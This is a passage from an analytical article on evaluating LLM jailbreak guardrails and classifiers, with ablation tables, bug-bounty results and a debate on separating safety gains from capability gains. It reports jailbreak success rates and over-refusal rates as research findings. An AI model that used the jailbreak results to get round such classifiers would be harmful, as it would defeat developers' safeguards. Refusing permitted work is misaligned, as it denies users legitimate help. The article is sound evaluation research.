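| GPT-4o | 32.65% → 53.98% | 3.98% → 6.02% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.37% → 60.96% | 13.49% → 6.75% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 45.66% → 58.07% | 15.18% → 6.63% |
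| o4-mini | 32.41% → 53.73% | 13.73% → 6.51% |
| GPT-5 | 47.34% → 57.36% | 15.70% → 6.16% |

Defense success rose by 16.53 points on average. In a separate test with o4-mini as the backbone, the reports' average quality score rose by 0.61 on a five-point scale, or about 15%.

The scoring rule favors the guarded systems. A guarded system succeeds if it stops or revises a risky query, but an unguarded one succeeds only if it refuses. Of the benchmark's 628 risky queries, 208 contain broken formatting or garbled text, or ask for an enormous amount of work, but are not harmful in the usual sense. One is a question about chess strategy in badly formed code. An unguarded model that sensibly answered it would fail, while a guard that tidied it up would succeed. An unguarded model that answered these 208 queries but refused all the other risky ones would score only 67%.

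The over-refusal rates are also hard to interpret. None of them matches a whole number of the benchmark's 200 safe queries, but nearly all match a whole number out of about 830, roughly the size of the whole benchmark. If the researchers divided by all the queries, the guarded o4-mini system's rate of 6.51% would mean it refused about 54 of the 200 safe queries, or 27%.

### The cumulative ablation and the guard swap

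Huang and colleagues added the guards one at a time, with o4-mini as both backbone and guard.

| Guards in place | Defense success | Gain | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.41% | – | 13.73% |
| Input | 45.06% | +12.65 | 6.39% |
| Input and plan | 48.43% | +3.37 | 6.51% |
| Input, plan and research | 50.12% | +1.69 | 6.75% |
| All four | 53.73% | +3.61 | 6.51% |

They conclude that the input guard contributes the most. It accounts for 59% of the gain when the guards are added in the order they act. But the output guard checks for the same categories of problem, so it might have caught many of the same cases by itself. Its 3.61 points measure only what it adds after the other three. The research guard's gain of 1.69 points comes from about 14 queries, so few that the gain could be due to chance.

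The fall in over-refusal is odd, because a guard that passes safe queries unchanged can't make the backbone refuse fewer of them. Either the input guard rewrote some safe queries into a form the backbone accepted, or the researchers counted refusals differently for the two systems. If rewriting was the cause, it directly improved a safety measure.

The researchers also changed the model inside the guards and kept o4-mini as the backbone:

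| Guard model | Defense success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 62.53% | 5.90% |
| o4-mini | 53.73% | 6.51% |
| GPT-4o | 53.61% | 3.73% |

Replacing o4-mini with GPT-5 as the guard model raised defense success by 8.8 points without raising over-refusal. This is about the same as the 8.7 points that the plan, research and output guards together added. Much of the protection therefore depends on the guard model's capability as well as the guardrail's design. However, o4-mini gave the best overall report quality, even though it was not the best guard model at handling risky queries.

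### Separating the checks from the editing

Neither experiment separates the effect of the safety checks from that of the editing, because every guard and every guard model did both. A few details suggest that much of the gain in quality came from the editing. With o4-mini as the backbone, the research guard detected at least one malicious source in only 12% of the test cases designed for this purpose. Adding this guard still made reports more coherent, probably more because it rated sources than because it removed malicious ones.

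Rewriting a query can also make the task easier. One query in the paper asks for a strategy of 50,000 words with at least 2,000 examples and 500 citations. The input guard reduced this to 3,000 words, 10 to 15 examples and 10 to 15 sources. An agent is much more likely to write a good report of that size, for reasons that have little to do with safety.

The quality scores have weaknesses too. A language model graded the reports, and its average was 4.48. When 11 doctoral students rated 30 of the reports, their average was 4.04. This gap wouldn't distort the comparison if it were the same for every system, but it would if the model gave higher scores for the guards' style of editing. The guards may also have stopped queries that would have produced poor reports, which would raise the average without improving any report.

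Two added versions of the system would separate most of the effects. They are easy to build because each guard already works in two steps, which the paper writes roughly as follows:

(category, severity) = f(message, context, memory)

(action, revised message) = π(category, severity, message)

The first step, f, classifies the content and rates its severity. The second, π, decides whether to stop the process, edit the content or let it through.

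- **Safety checks without editing.** The guards would classify content as before and stop anything with the highest severity, but pass everything else along unchanged. The research guard would remove malicious sources without rating the others.
- **Editing without safety checks.** The same model would make the same number of calls to clarify queries, improve plans, rate sources and polish reports. Its instructions would not mention safety, and it could not stop the process.

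Comparing these two versions with the unguarded system would show what checks and general editing each achieve alone. If editing alone raised defense success, part of the published safety gain would come from general improvement. If checks alone raised report quality, safer sources or plans might have improved the reports. A version with both would complete the factorial design. Comparing it with the original DeepResearchGuard would show whether edits aimed specifically at unsafe content add anything.

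The version with editing alone would also control for most of the extra computation. The guards use about 19,000 tokens per query, and with o4-mini as the backbone, they increase the average running time from 3 minutes to 8. People also reviewed the guards' uncertain decisions, which came up in 5% to 11% of queries. The reviewers disagreed with the guards only once or twice per run, so human review probably explains little of the gain.

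All versions need the same definition of success. A blinded judge could decide whether each response is harmful. The evaluators should report the 208 malformed or oversized queries separately and compare report quality only on queries where every version produced a report.

### When a plain ablation is enough

Removing one part at a time is enough when a developer only wants to know whether to keep that part in an otherwise fixed system. If removing a filter lets many more attacks through and everything else stays the same, the filter is worth keeping for safety, whatever its Shapley value. If removing a part changes nothing, the result is harder to interpret because another part may be doing the same job. Before dropping several parts that each seem unnecessary, the developer should test the system with all of them removed at once.

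A plain ablation can also estimate how much a part's own decisions matter if those decisions can change the outcome in many cases. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş built a second system from public classifiers. In that system, 48% of the inputs that reached the arbitrator were attacks, and many of its "harmless" verdicts could let an input through. Removing the arbitrator changed 1,288 or 2,253 decisions, depending on what happened to its inputs. Fixing its verdict changed 1,288 or 721. These figures are much closer together than BARBICAN's, and the arbitrator mattered in every case.

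To check whether the order of adding parts matters, evaluators can test each part alone and then test the full defense without it. If the part's effect is about the same both times, order probably makes little difference. With four guards, this takes ten versions of the system, including the undefended system and the full defense, compared with 16 for a full factorial experiment. Huang and colleagues had already tested four of the ten, so they would have needed only six more.

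## How well do recent guardrail studies isolate the guardrail's own effect?

Whether a study isolates the guardrail's effect depends on what the researchers held fixed and what else changed when they added the guardrail. Most recent studies use the same backbone model with and without the guardrail in at least one comparison, which rules out a stronger backbone as the explanation for any safety gain there. The gain could usually still come from the capability of the guardrail's own model, its general strictness, its familiarity with the test, or a lack of effort by the attackers.

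### What the percentages are relative to

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a guardrail that Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping people make weapons of mass destruction. The "constitution" is a list of rules about permitted and forbidden content. A language model uses the rules to write training examples for two classifiers, an input filter and an output filter that can cut an answer off partway.

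With the classifiers on, the system refused more than 95% of held-out jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without them. Refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the system took 23.7% more computation. Only the classifiers differed, so a better backbone can't explain the result. The small rise in refusals also makes general strictness an unlikely explanation, but it is measured across all traffic, most of which has nothing to do with chemistry. If 1% of requests were about chemistry and all the extra refusals fell on them, the system would refuse an additional 38% of those requests.

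The paper's best-known result comes from an earlier prototype. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten forbidden questions. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype used a larger classifier model and refused far more harmless requests than the later version with the 0.38-point increase in refusals, so the two results don't show that one system achieved both.

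*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions of the guardrail. The first is the paper's own rebuild of the 2025 design. The second uses an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. The third is a cascade, in which a classifier that needs little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more. The fourth uses a linear probe for the first screen. The probe is a weighted sum of the guarded model's internal activations and takes almost no compute.

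| System | Classifier compute | Serious jailbreaks found | Per million attack queries | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 100 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 3.5 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Here, a jailbreak counts as serious if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

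The final version uses about 29 times less compute than the 2025 design. The 40-fold cut reported in the abstract is relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four. The final version's refusal rate is 0.05%, about a third lower than the 0.073% of the rebuilt 2025 design. The paper also compares it with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, which suggests a fall of almost seven eighths, but the rebuilt design is the fairer comparison. The final version refuses more than the two intermediate ones.

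### When the architecture and the classifier model change together

Several other things changed between these four systems:

| System | Guarded model | Classifier models | Bounty rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Haiku 3.5 for prompts, a smaller model for answers | Original |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | Haiku 3.5 | Original |
| Cascade | Claude Opus 4 | Haiku 4.5 and a model about a third its size | Revised |
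| Final version | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 and a linear probe | Revised |

No two rows differ only in architecture. The change to an exchange classifier comes closest, because Cunningham and colleagues kept the same training method and set both systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. But they also used Haiku 3.5 instead of a smaller model to read the answers, so the improvement could come from seeing the prompt and answer together or from using a more capable model. Testing a Haiku 3.5 classifier that reads only the answers would separate these effects.

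The guarded model also changed at this step. Cunningham and colleagues argue that this matters little because the classifiers provide most of the protection, but their own data give some reason to doubt this. Two jailbreaks that disguise both the request and the answer cut Opus 4's accuracy on the GPQA knowledge test from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. A guarded model that handled such disguises better would give attackers more detailed answers, so more of their attempts would count as serious.

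The counts are also small. The 2025 design had 13 serious jailbreaks and the final version had one, but if both were equally easy to break, the final version would still have one or none of the 14 about 15% of the time. The evidence is stronger for the three newer systems combined, which had 8 serious jailbreaks in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the 2025 design. If each discovery is independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the newer systems' favor about 4.5% of the time.

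The compute savings are easier to split between the updated classifier and the cascade design. The full cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. Updating the second-stage classifier would have cut compute threefold by itself, so the cascade design accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8.

Ablations on a fixed set of about 7,000 attack exchanges separate the effects of some of the remaining components. Every classifier tested had the same 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat. The probe did almost as well as the Haiku 4.5 classifier. The ablations also covered all four combinations of two changes to the probe's training. One change averages the probe's scores over neighboring tokens, and the other gives more weight to the places where its scores are highest. Each change helped by itself, and the two together helped most.

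The most informative ablation pairs the Haiku 4.5 classifier with either the probe or the smaller external classifier. The pairing with the probe stopped more attacks, even though the probe uses far less compute, so neither extra computation nor simply having a second classifier can explain the benefit. The probe's scores also agreed less with Haiku's than the external classifier's did, which suggests that the probe detects different signs of an attack.

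This comparison also has weaknesses. The researchers chose the weights for each pair using the test data, although equal weights did nearly as well for the pair that included the probe. The probe also flagged more harmless science requests, a problem that doesn't show up when the threshold is set on general conversations. The attackers may have written their prompts to get past external classifiers, which would favor the probe. None of the ablations compares Haiku 3.5 and Haiku 4.5 in the same architecture, so the newer classifier model's contribution to robustness remains unknown.

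### Same backbone, different guard models

In a survey of jailbreak defenses, Wang and colleagues attached 13 guardrail configurations to the same underlying model, Llama 3 8B, and tested them against nine attacks. GuardReasoner, a guard model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, defended best. When it checked prompts, average attack success fell from 23.7% to 13.5%, which Wang and colleagues credit to the reasoning. But GuardReasoner also used the most memory and added a long delay, and it came last in a ranking that gave equal weight to delay, memory, false alarms and two security measures.

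The fixed backbone rules out one explanation, but the guards differ in their own models, training data and computation. WildGuard, which doesn't reason first, let through 14.3% of attacks on average, only 0.8 points more than GuardReasoner, which does. That gap means little, because attack success can shift by several points by chance. In an attack called X-Teaming, it rose from 91% to 96% when a perplexity filter, which looks for garbled text, was added, even though the filter blocked no prompts. A five-point shift on one of the nine attacks moves the average by about 0.6 points. In Na's comparison, where two guards had the same base model and training examples, written reasoning gave no benefit.

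GuardReasoner's effect also varied widely between attacks. More than half of its average improvement came from one attack, LLM-Fuzzer, whose success rate fell from 49% to 1%. X-Teaming still succeeded 92% of the time.

*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar design with simulated household robots. The researchers gave a robot controlled by GPT-4o 300 safe instructions and 300 unsafe ones, disguised the unsafe ones with five kinds of jailbreak, and tested the robot with each of six guardrails. They attribute any difference in performance to the guardrail alone. That is right for each guardrail as a whole, but the guardrails use very different amounts of computation. AgentSpec checks fixed rules almost instantly, MADRA has several language models debate each instruction for about 10 seconds, and RoboSafe takes about 23 seconds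 per task.

RoboSafe cut the share of attacks that ended in physical harm from 47.7% to 5.8%, which makes it look like the strongest defense, but random stopping could account for about 94% of that reduction. RoboSafe intervened in 91% of safe tasks, almost as often as in attacks (93%), and the robot completed only 11.3% of safe tasks, down from 64.8%. Halting runs at random until safe-task completion fell that far would reduce harm to about 8.4%. Llama Guard, which reads only the text of the instruction, left harm at 20.1% but intercepted just 2.7% of safe tasks, so it was far better at distinguishing attacks from safe tasks.

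The benchmark also includes an ablation that keeps the guard model and changes only its input. When Llama Guard checked the robot's plan, adding the camera image lowered the share of attacks it caught from 56% to 34% and its false alarm rate from 22% to 12%. The paper suggests that the ordinary household scene dilutes the signs of danger. Greater leniency alone would explain about 16 points of the 22-point drop in attacks caught, according to the signal detection formula.

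With a second planning model, DeepSeek-V3.2, the overall ranking stayed the same, but harm under MADRA's protection rose from 13.4% to 24.6%. The paper attributes this to some attacks adapting to the robot's planning model, but it describes one of the two attacks in question as a template that puts a made-up context before the instruction. MADRA missed 30% of those attacks with GPT-4o as the planner and 61% with DeepSeek, while Llama Guard missed 38% both times. Both guards read the instruction before any planning, so changing the planner shouldn't affect either much. Perhaps the models inside MADRA changed along with the planner.

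### Familiarity with the test

A guard model can also score well because its training data resembles the test data. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama Guard 3 to detect harmful behavior by AI companions, such as manipulation or control, and named the resulting model CompanionGuard. Its 16,846 training examples and 857 test examples came from the same set of simulated conversations.

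After training, CompanionGuard's macro-F1, the average F1 score over 13 kinds of harm and a "safe" class, rose from 20.20 to 68.31. The base model and the written policy stayed the same, so the gain came from the training. On the simpler question of whether a reply was safe, CompanionGuard's F1 of 77.46 was slightly lower than those of two general models without this training, GPT-5.6 Luna (78.61) and Claude Sonnet 5 (78.33). But F1 is not very informative here. Because 528 of the 857 examples were unsafe, a detector that called everything unsafe would score 76.25.

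Combining the published accuracy and F1 scores gives more useful figures:

| Guard or judge | Unsafe replies caught | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 with the same policy | 16% | 3% | 0.82 |
| CompanionGuard | 74% | 27% | 1.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82% | 44% | 1.06 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94% | 73% | 0.96 |

CompanionGuard is the best of the four at telling unsafe replies from safe ones, but most of its improvement over the original Llama Guard comes from being stricter. At a threshold low enough to match CompanionGuard's 27% false alarm rate, the original should catch about 58% of unsafe replies. Better discrimination therefore accounts for about 16 points of CompanionGuard's 58-point gain in the share of unsafe replies caught.

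Some of that discrimination may come from learning how this dataset assigns labels. Claude Sonnet 5 produced the labels and was given the harm each conversation was meant to test. When the same model judged the examples without that information, it agreed with only 72% of the labels. CompanionGuard's gains were also smaller on two outside sets of real conversations, where macro-F1 rose from 17.34 to 19.11 and from 23.34 to 41.52.

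Liao and colleagues also tested the effect of cutting each unsafe conversation off at its first harmful reply, which they did to show the guard where the harm began. Training on whole conversations gave a macro-F1 of 67.33, so the cutting added only about one point. They didn't train a guard on the same number of general safety examples, which would have shown how much the companion conversations contributed.

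Familiarity with the prompts may also explain high scores on public tests. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy on the new ones was only 33.8% (± 8.2 points).

These two figures aren't directly comparable, because the public set included about 500 harmless prompts while all but ten of the new prompts were harmful. This difference hardly matters for Qwen3Guard, whose published scores imply that it caught about 91% of the harmful public prompts and at most 36% of the harmful new ones. But it explains nearly all of the reported 26-point gap for Llama Guard 3 8B, which caught about 22% of the harmful public prompts and between 19% and 27% of the harmful new ones.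 Llama Guard rarely flags anything, so the harmless prompts raised its public score.

Qwen3Guard's score may have dropped because the model had trained on the public prompts, but Young acknowledges that this is unproven. The new prompts were also harder because they disguised harmful requests as ordinary business or research. In *BELLS-O*, the same family of models did well on plainly harmful requests, including some written by a language model, which suggests that disguise accounts for at least part of the drop. Testing the model on public prompts rewritten in the same professional style, and on new prompts written in a plain style, would separate the effect of familiarity from that of difficulty.

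### Adding one step at a time

Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026), in *RAIL Guard*, test their own company's guardrail, which scores an agent's answers and proposed tool calls. Like DeepResearchGuard, it revises failures as well as blocking them. They ran the same scenarios on four backbones under four conditions:

| Guardrail | Unsafe tool calls | p-value compared with no guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6% | – |
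| Check the agent's text | 8.1% | 0.060 |
| Check each tool call before it runs | 7.7% | 0.027 |
| Check each tool call and have the agent revise blocked plans | 7.1% | 0.007 |

The abstract attributes a 33% reduction to checking tool calls, but that figure comes from the last row, which also includes revision; checking alone achieved 27%. Revision added a further 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.614). The percentages are consistent with 1,000 harmful runs per condition. If that is the sample size, the 95% interval for revision's effect runs from 1.7 points worse to 2.9 points better.

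Given this design, we would expect revision to have only a small effect on safety, because the agents revised a plan only 31 times, and each time the check had already stopped the unsafe call. Revision could still help the agents finish their tasks another way.

A separate experiment on written answers has a better control. Verma and colleagues tried three ways to fix 426 answers that had failed the guardrail's quality score. When the same model tried again without feedback, up to three times, 49.1% passed. With feedback on what was wrong, 60.3% passed. When a different, safety-tuned model rewrote the answers using the feedback, 96.9% passed.

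The retries without feedback are a useful control because answers chosen for their low scores often do better on a second attempt. Feedback added 11 points over these retries. The other 37 points came with a change of model, and the new model's instructions also named the eight qualities the guardrail grades. In its main comparison, 96.9% with 49.1%, the paper therefore attributes gains to the feedback loop that may have come from the new model. The rewritten answers were also less useful, averaging 3.65 out of 5 compared with 4.70 for the originals. Feedback to the original model left usefulness about the same, at 4.78.

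### Equal attack effort

*AutoDojo* uses an extension of AgentDojo to show that attack success can be low on a fixed test but rise considerably once attackers adapt to the defense, although some defenses still provide real protection. Comparisons therefore need to apply equal attack effort to every version.

Anthropic's bounty programs show how difficult it is to isolate a guardrail's effect. Cunningham and colleagues divide the number of serious jailbreaks by the number of queries, which adjusts for the quantity of attacks on each system but not their quality. For the last two systems, they raised the top reward to $35,000, paid less for attacks that worked on fewer questions, replaced four of the eight questions, and gave participants the old ones for practice. Better preparation could make those systems look weaker than they are, while lower pay for partial successes could make them look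 stronger. The results also depend on the attackers' skill. No bounty participant found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions against the cascade, but experts outside the program did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

A fairer program would run all the versions at the same time, with the same questions, rewards and information. It would assign each participant to several versions in random order, as Zaremba and colleagues did with levels of reasoning. It would also need about 2.2 million queries against each system, three times as many as in Anthropic's largest campaign, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 18.7 to 8.9 serious jailbreaks per million queries. It would probably need fewer if it scored every attempt by how many questions it got answered, instead of counting only the rare attacks that get nearly all of them answered.

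## Does it matter where a safety gain comes from?

Separating a guardrail's own effect from that of a capability gain bundled with it requires extra test systems and often many more attacks. Whether the extra testing is worthwhile depends on the decision the result has to support.

### The operator's view

Suppose a new release of an email agent cuts attack success from 40% to 10% and blocks no more harmless work than before. Customers are better protected whether the filter or the new backbone model stopped the attacks. On this view, an operator should pick the system that causes the least harm at an acceptable cost, regardless of why it causes less harm.

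Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, defend a definition that fits this view. They count research as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, and they argue that people should judge each effort on its merits. They are not writing about guardrails, and mainly want to show that work on bias and privacy belongs in the field alongside work on catastrophes. But their definition does not exclude methods that also make a model more capable. Ren and colleagues define the field more narrowly, as research goals that are empirically separable from general progress in capability.

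### Differential safety progress

The reasoning behind the narrower definition goes back to Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. A more intelligent model can avoid mistakes more easily, but it can also do more damage in the wrong hands. A researcher trying to improve a safety score may also make the model more capable, a side effect that Hendrycks and Mazeika call a capabilities externality. They prefer improving safety alone, because the effect on overall risk is unclear when capability rises too. They ask researchers to measure a method's effect on both general capability and safety, and to improve safety by more than would have happened "by default".

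Ren and colleagues call this differential safety progress, meaning technical improvements that raise safety disproportionately compared with a system's other properties. Their argument is mostly about where safety researchers should put their effort. Developers will train more capable models anyway, so any safety problem that capability solves will shrink without safety researchers' help, and they should work on the problems that will persist or get worse. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a blog post about the paper, adds that safety work may get only a small share of computing power once AI systems are doing AI research, so none of that share should go to goals that amount to making models smarter.

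Hendrycks and Mazeika also speak of improving a "safety-capabilities ratio", which shouldn't be taken literally. A ratio would rank a method that adds one point of safety and no capability above a method that adds twenty points of safety and one of capability.

### Would the gain have arrived anyway?

The case for differential progress depends on a forecast that correlations between safety and capability scores only weakly support. A commenter on the blog post (shash42) pointed out that more capable models are usually newer and may have had more safety work done on them. If so, the safety work could have produced the correlation rather than the capability. They added that researchers could lower a benchmark's correlation just by choosing more models with safety interventions.

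One of the post's authors, adamk, agreed that the correlations are not causal and may not hold for later models, but defended them as a starting point for asking which problems will persist. The concession matters because safety researchers' own work may be the reason a problem's benchmark tracks capability. If they then abandoned the problem because of that correlation, progress on it could stop.

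Another commenter, nostalgebraist, questioned the use of both correlation and slope to judge how open a benchmark is to misuse. Once the correlation is known, the slope only adds information about how widely the models' scores vary. The commenter adamk largely agreed here too. If models of very different capability get similar safety scores, a method that targets safety should stand out even when the correlation is high.

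Some recent results suggest that safety often doesn't arrive with capability. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, scores models on capability and on avoiding physical and social harm. These are the differences between models from the same developer:

| Models compared | Capability | Avoiding harm |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 → Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.71 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 3 Flash → Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.61 | +0.11 |
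| Gemini 3 Flash → Gemini 3.5 Flash | +0.58 | +0.05 |

If a guardrail raised the harm score on this benchmark by half a point, a better backbone would be unlikely to explain it. But the models in each pair may also differ in their safety training, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of capability.

In their audit of agent-safety benchmarks, Wang and colleagues adjusted for capability and found that the developer accounted for about a third of the remaining variation in how models ranked on avoiding blackmail and leaks, and more than half on resisting jailbreaks. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, reports that fine-tuning aimed at safety reduced vulnerability much more than greater capability alone would predict. Developers' safety work seems to matter a good deal, at least for these behaviors.

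### Total and direct effects

The operator wants to know how much less harm the new system causes. Ren and colleagues want to know how much safer it is than its capability alone would make it. Both questions have a precise form. Let Y(g, c) be the attack success rate of a system with capability c, where g is 1 if the safety component is present and 0 if it isn't. If capability is C₀ before the release and C₁ after it, then

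total effect = Y(1, C₁) − Y(0, C₀)

direct effect at capability c = Y(1, c) − Y(0, c)

Statisticians call the second quantity a controlled direct effect. Here is an invented example:

| Attack success | Original capability | Higher capability |
|---|---|---|
| Without the safety component | 40% | 35% |
| With the safety component | 34% | 15% |

The total effect is 15 − 40 = −25 points. The direct effect is −6 points at the original capability, which leaves −19 for capability, and −20 points at the higher capability, which leaves −5. As in a factorial experiment, the split is not unique when the two causes interact. *Longitudinal Mediation Analysis Using Natural Effect Models* (2019) also makes this point.

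Different decisions need different comparisons:

| Decision | What to compare |
|---|---|
| Whether to deploy a release | The whole new system with the current one (total effect) |
| Whether to keep or buy a component | The backbone that will actually run, with and without it |
| Which research to fund | The expected gain with what would happen without the funding |
| What to claim in public | Whatever the wording implies |

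In the example, the developer could truthfully say that the release cut attack success by 25 points, but not that the safety component did. The developer should also name the test, because Desai and colleagues found that even benchmarks for the same safety concept often rank models differently.

A research funder can't rely on the direct effect alone. A new filter may have a large direct effect, but if three other companies were about to release something similar, the gain would have happened anyway. A training method might reduce harm by teaching a skill that nobody else was working on. That gain would not have happened otherwise, even though it comes through capability.

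### When capability is the mechanism

A new backbone that ships with a filter is a co-intervention, and the developer can install either one without the other. The case is harder when the safety component itself changes capability. For example, a developer might train a model to think carefully about its safety rules, which makes it better at reasoning, and the better reasoning leads it to break the rules less often. Reasoning is then a mediator, a variable that the treatment changes and that in turn changes the outcome. This is realistic, since Zaremba and colleagues found that extra reasoning alone made several kinds of attack fail more often.

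Mediation analysis tries to divide a treatment's total effect into an indirect part, which passes through the mediator, and a direct part, which doesn't. Nguyen, Schmid and Stuart (2019), in *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher*, illustrate the difficulty with a college preparation program that may work partly by making students more self-aware. A trial can compare students who took the program with students who didn't. To isolate the effect through self-awareness, researchers would also need students who took the program but whose self-awareness it left unchanged, and they can't observe such a group. Random assignment therefore reveals the total effect but not, by itself, these two parts, as *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) explains.

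If the mediator is the length of the model's reasoning, guardrail evaluators can control it by capping the number of tokens. But if training has changed how well the model reasons, they can't restore the old reasoning while keeping the rest of the training.

Holding capability fixed may not make sense. If "capability" includes skill at applying a rule to a new case, the direct effect would require a model to get better at applying its safety rules without improving at that skill. *On the Use of Instrumental Variables in Mediation Analysis* (2022) notes that a controlled direct effect assumes someone could set the mediator to a chosen value for everyone, which may be unrealistic.

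Where evaluators can fix the mediator, the result is easy to misread. If they cut off the trained model's reasoning after a few words, the training may seem to do nothing, just as a blood pressure drug would seem useless in a study that kept every patient's blood pressure constant. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) criticizes controlled direct effects more generally for leaving out the indirect effects that mediation analysis is meant to find.

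Comparing only models with equal capability scores can also create bias. In an invented example, models start with a capability score of 50, and safety training and cleaner training data each add 10 points. Cleaner data also lowers attack success from 30% to 20%, while safety training has no effect on it. Among models that score 60, those with safety training must have ordinary data, and those without it must have cleaner data. Attacks succeed 30% of the time against the first group and 20% against the second, so safety training appears to make models more vulnerable. Choosing at random which models get the training wouldn't prevent this, because the evaluator selects on capability afterwards.

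A better approach is to use a matched control that a developer could build. The developer takes two copies of the same model, trains one to reason about its safety rules, and gives the other the same amount of reasoning practice on law or mathematics problems. The developer doesn't have to hold either copy's capability fixed, so the comparison avoids both problems. It doesn't show how much of the first copy's gain comes from better reasoning, but few decisions depend on that.

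### Objections to the distinction

The forum post *Safety isn't safety without a social model* calls the division between safety and capability a myth and argues that advances in safety almost always speed up AI development too. Tools for understanding a model's internals, for example, also help developers build the next one.

*Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*, a more recent post, argues that many of the same weaknesses, such as poor reasoning on questions with no answer key, hold back both safety research and general AI research. Its best example is the prompt "let's think step by step", which looked like a narrow trick but helped lead to reasoning models. One commenter replied that some skills can be improved separately. For example, a speaker of Ainu, a language with very few speakers, could make models much better at ethical debates in Ainu without making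 them much better at it in English. The commenter also expects safety researchers to add little to general capabilities because AI companies already work so hard on them.

These objections are strong against classifying research projects as either safety or capabilities, but weaker against measuring one method's effects on both. Hendrycks and Mazeika themselves advise against a "safety vs. capabilities" framing. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* says the ideal is to find training techniques that tie as many safety properties as possible to capability. A method that made models follow safety rules more reliably as their reasoning improved would meet that ideal. The resulting strong correlation between safety scores and capability would be a sign of successful safety research.

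### Practical reasons to separate the effects

Even an operator who cares only about the total effect will eventually change the backbone. In the example with the 25-point fall, if a company switched back to the less capable model to save money, attack success would rise from 15% to 34% with the safety component still in place.

Protection that comes from incompetence has the opposite problem, because it can disappear when the model is upgraded. AgentHarm, one of the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues audited, tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, and it counts a failed attempt as safe. Of the 18 models they compared, Llama 3.1 8B had the highest AgentHarm safety score (0.89) and the second-lowest score on the GPQA knowledge test (30.4%). It may have scored well on safety partly because it failed at harmful tasks it attempted. That can't be the whole explanation, since Mistral Nemo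 had the lowest GPQA score but a safety score of only 0.35.

Separating the effects can also save money. If the new backbone provides nearly all the protection, the operator can remove the filter and avoid its delays and false alarms. If the filter provides nearly all of it, the operator may not need the more expensive backbone.

The most serious reason is that added capability can make successful misuse more harmful. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 might be judged less safe than GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, because GPT-5 can help with tasks like weapon design that GPT-2 can't. Attack success rates don't measure how much harm a successful attack could do.

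Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts on an agent, 10% succeed, and each success does $500 of damage, or $50,000 in total. A new release adds a filter and a stronger backbone. The attack success rate falls to 6%, but each success now does $1,000 of damage because the agent is more capable. Total damage rises to $60,000 even though the safety score has improved. If a filter on the old backbone had achieved the same 6%, total damage would have fallen to $30,000.

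## What should a report on a jailbreak defense contain?

Readers can separate a guardrail's effect from a capability gain only if the developer ran the right comparisons and published the results. Since 2023, medical researchers have had a checklist for reporting trials that test several treatments at once. Government institutes and research groups have published guidance on testing AI systems and their safeguards, but none of the recommendations discussed below includes a capability-matched control.

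### The CONSORT checklist for factorial trials

CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) lists what a report of a randomized trial should include. *Reporting of Factorial Randomized Trials Extension of the CONSORT 2010 Statement* (Kahan, Hall and colleagues, 2023) adapts it for trials that test two or more treatments in the same participants, changing 16 of the 37 items and adding one.

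*Mixed-methods study to develop extensions to the SPIRIT and CONSORT statements* (Hall, Juszczak and colleagues, 2025) explains why and how the group did this. In a review of 100 two-by-two trials published between 2015 and 2018, most reports gave no reason for using a factorial design, and many did not assess whether the treatments interacted. The researchers collected 31 recommendations from papers on trial methods and put them to 104 people in a Delphi survey, in which participants rate each recommendation, see how the others rated it and rate it again. A recommendation passed if at least 70% called it critical and fewer than 15% called it unimportant.

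After three survey rounds, 49 of 52 proposals had passed, including those for a companion checklist on trial plans. The survey removed little, so a meeting of 15 people, nine of them from the study team, did most of the trimming and wording. The checklist reflects the opinion of experts, mostly British and mostly statisticians. Hall and colleagues do not test whether it improves reporting.

Four of its requirements apply directly to guardrails.

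Authors have to give their reason for using a factorial design and say whether they expect an interaction. Kahan and colleagues explain in their 2025 guidance that one trial can rarely test two treatments efficiently and also measure their interaction.

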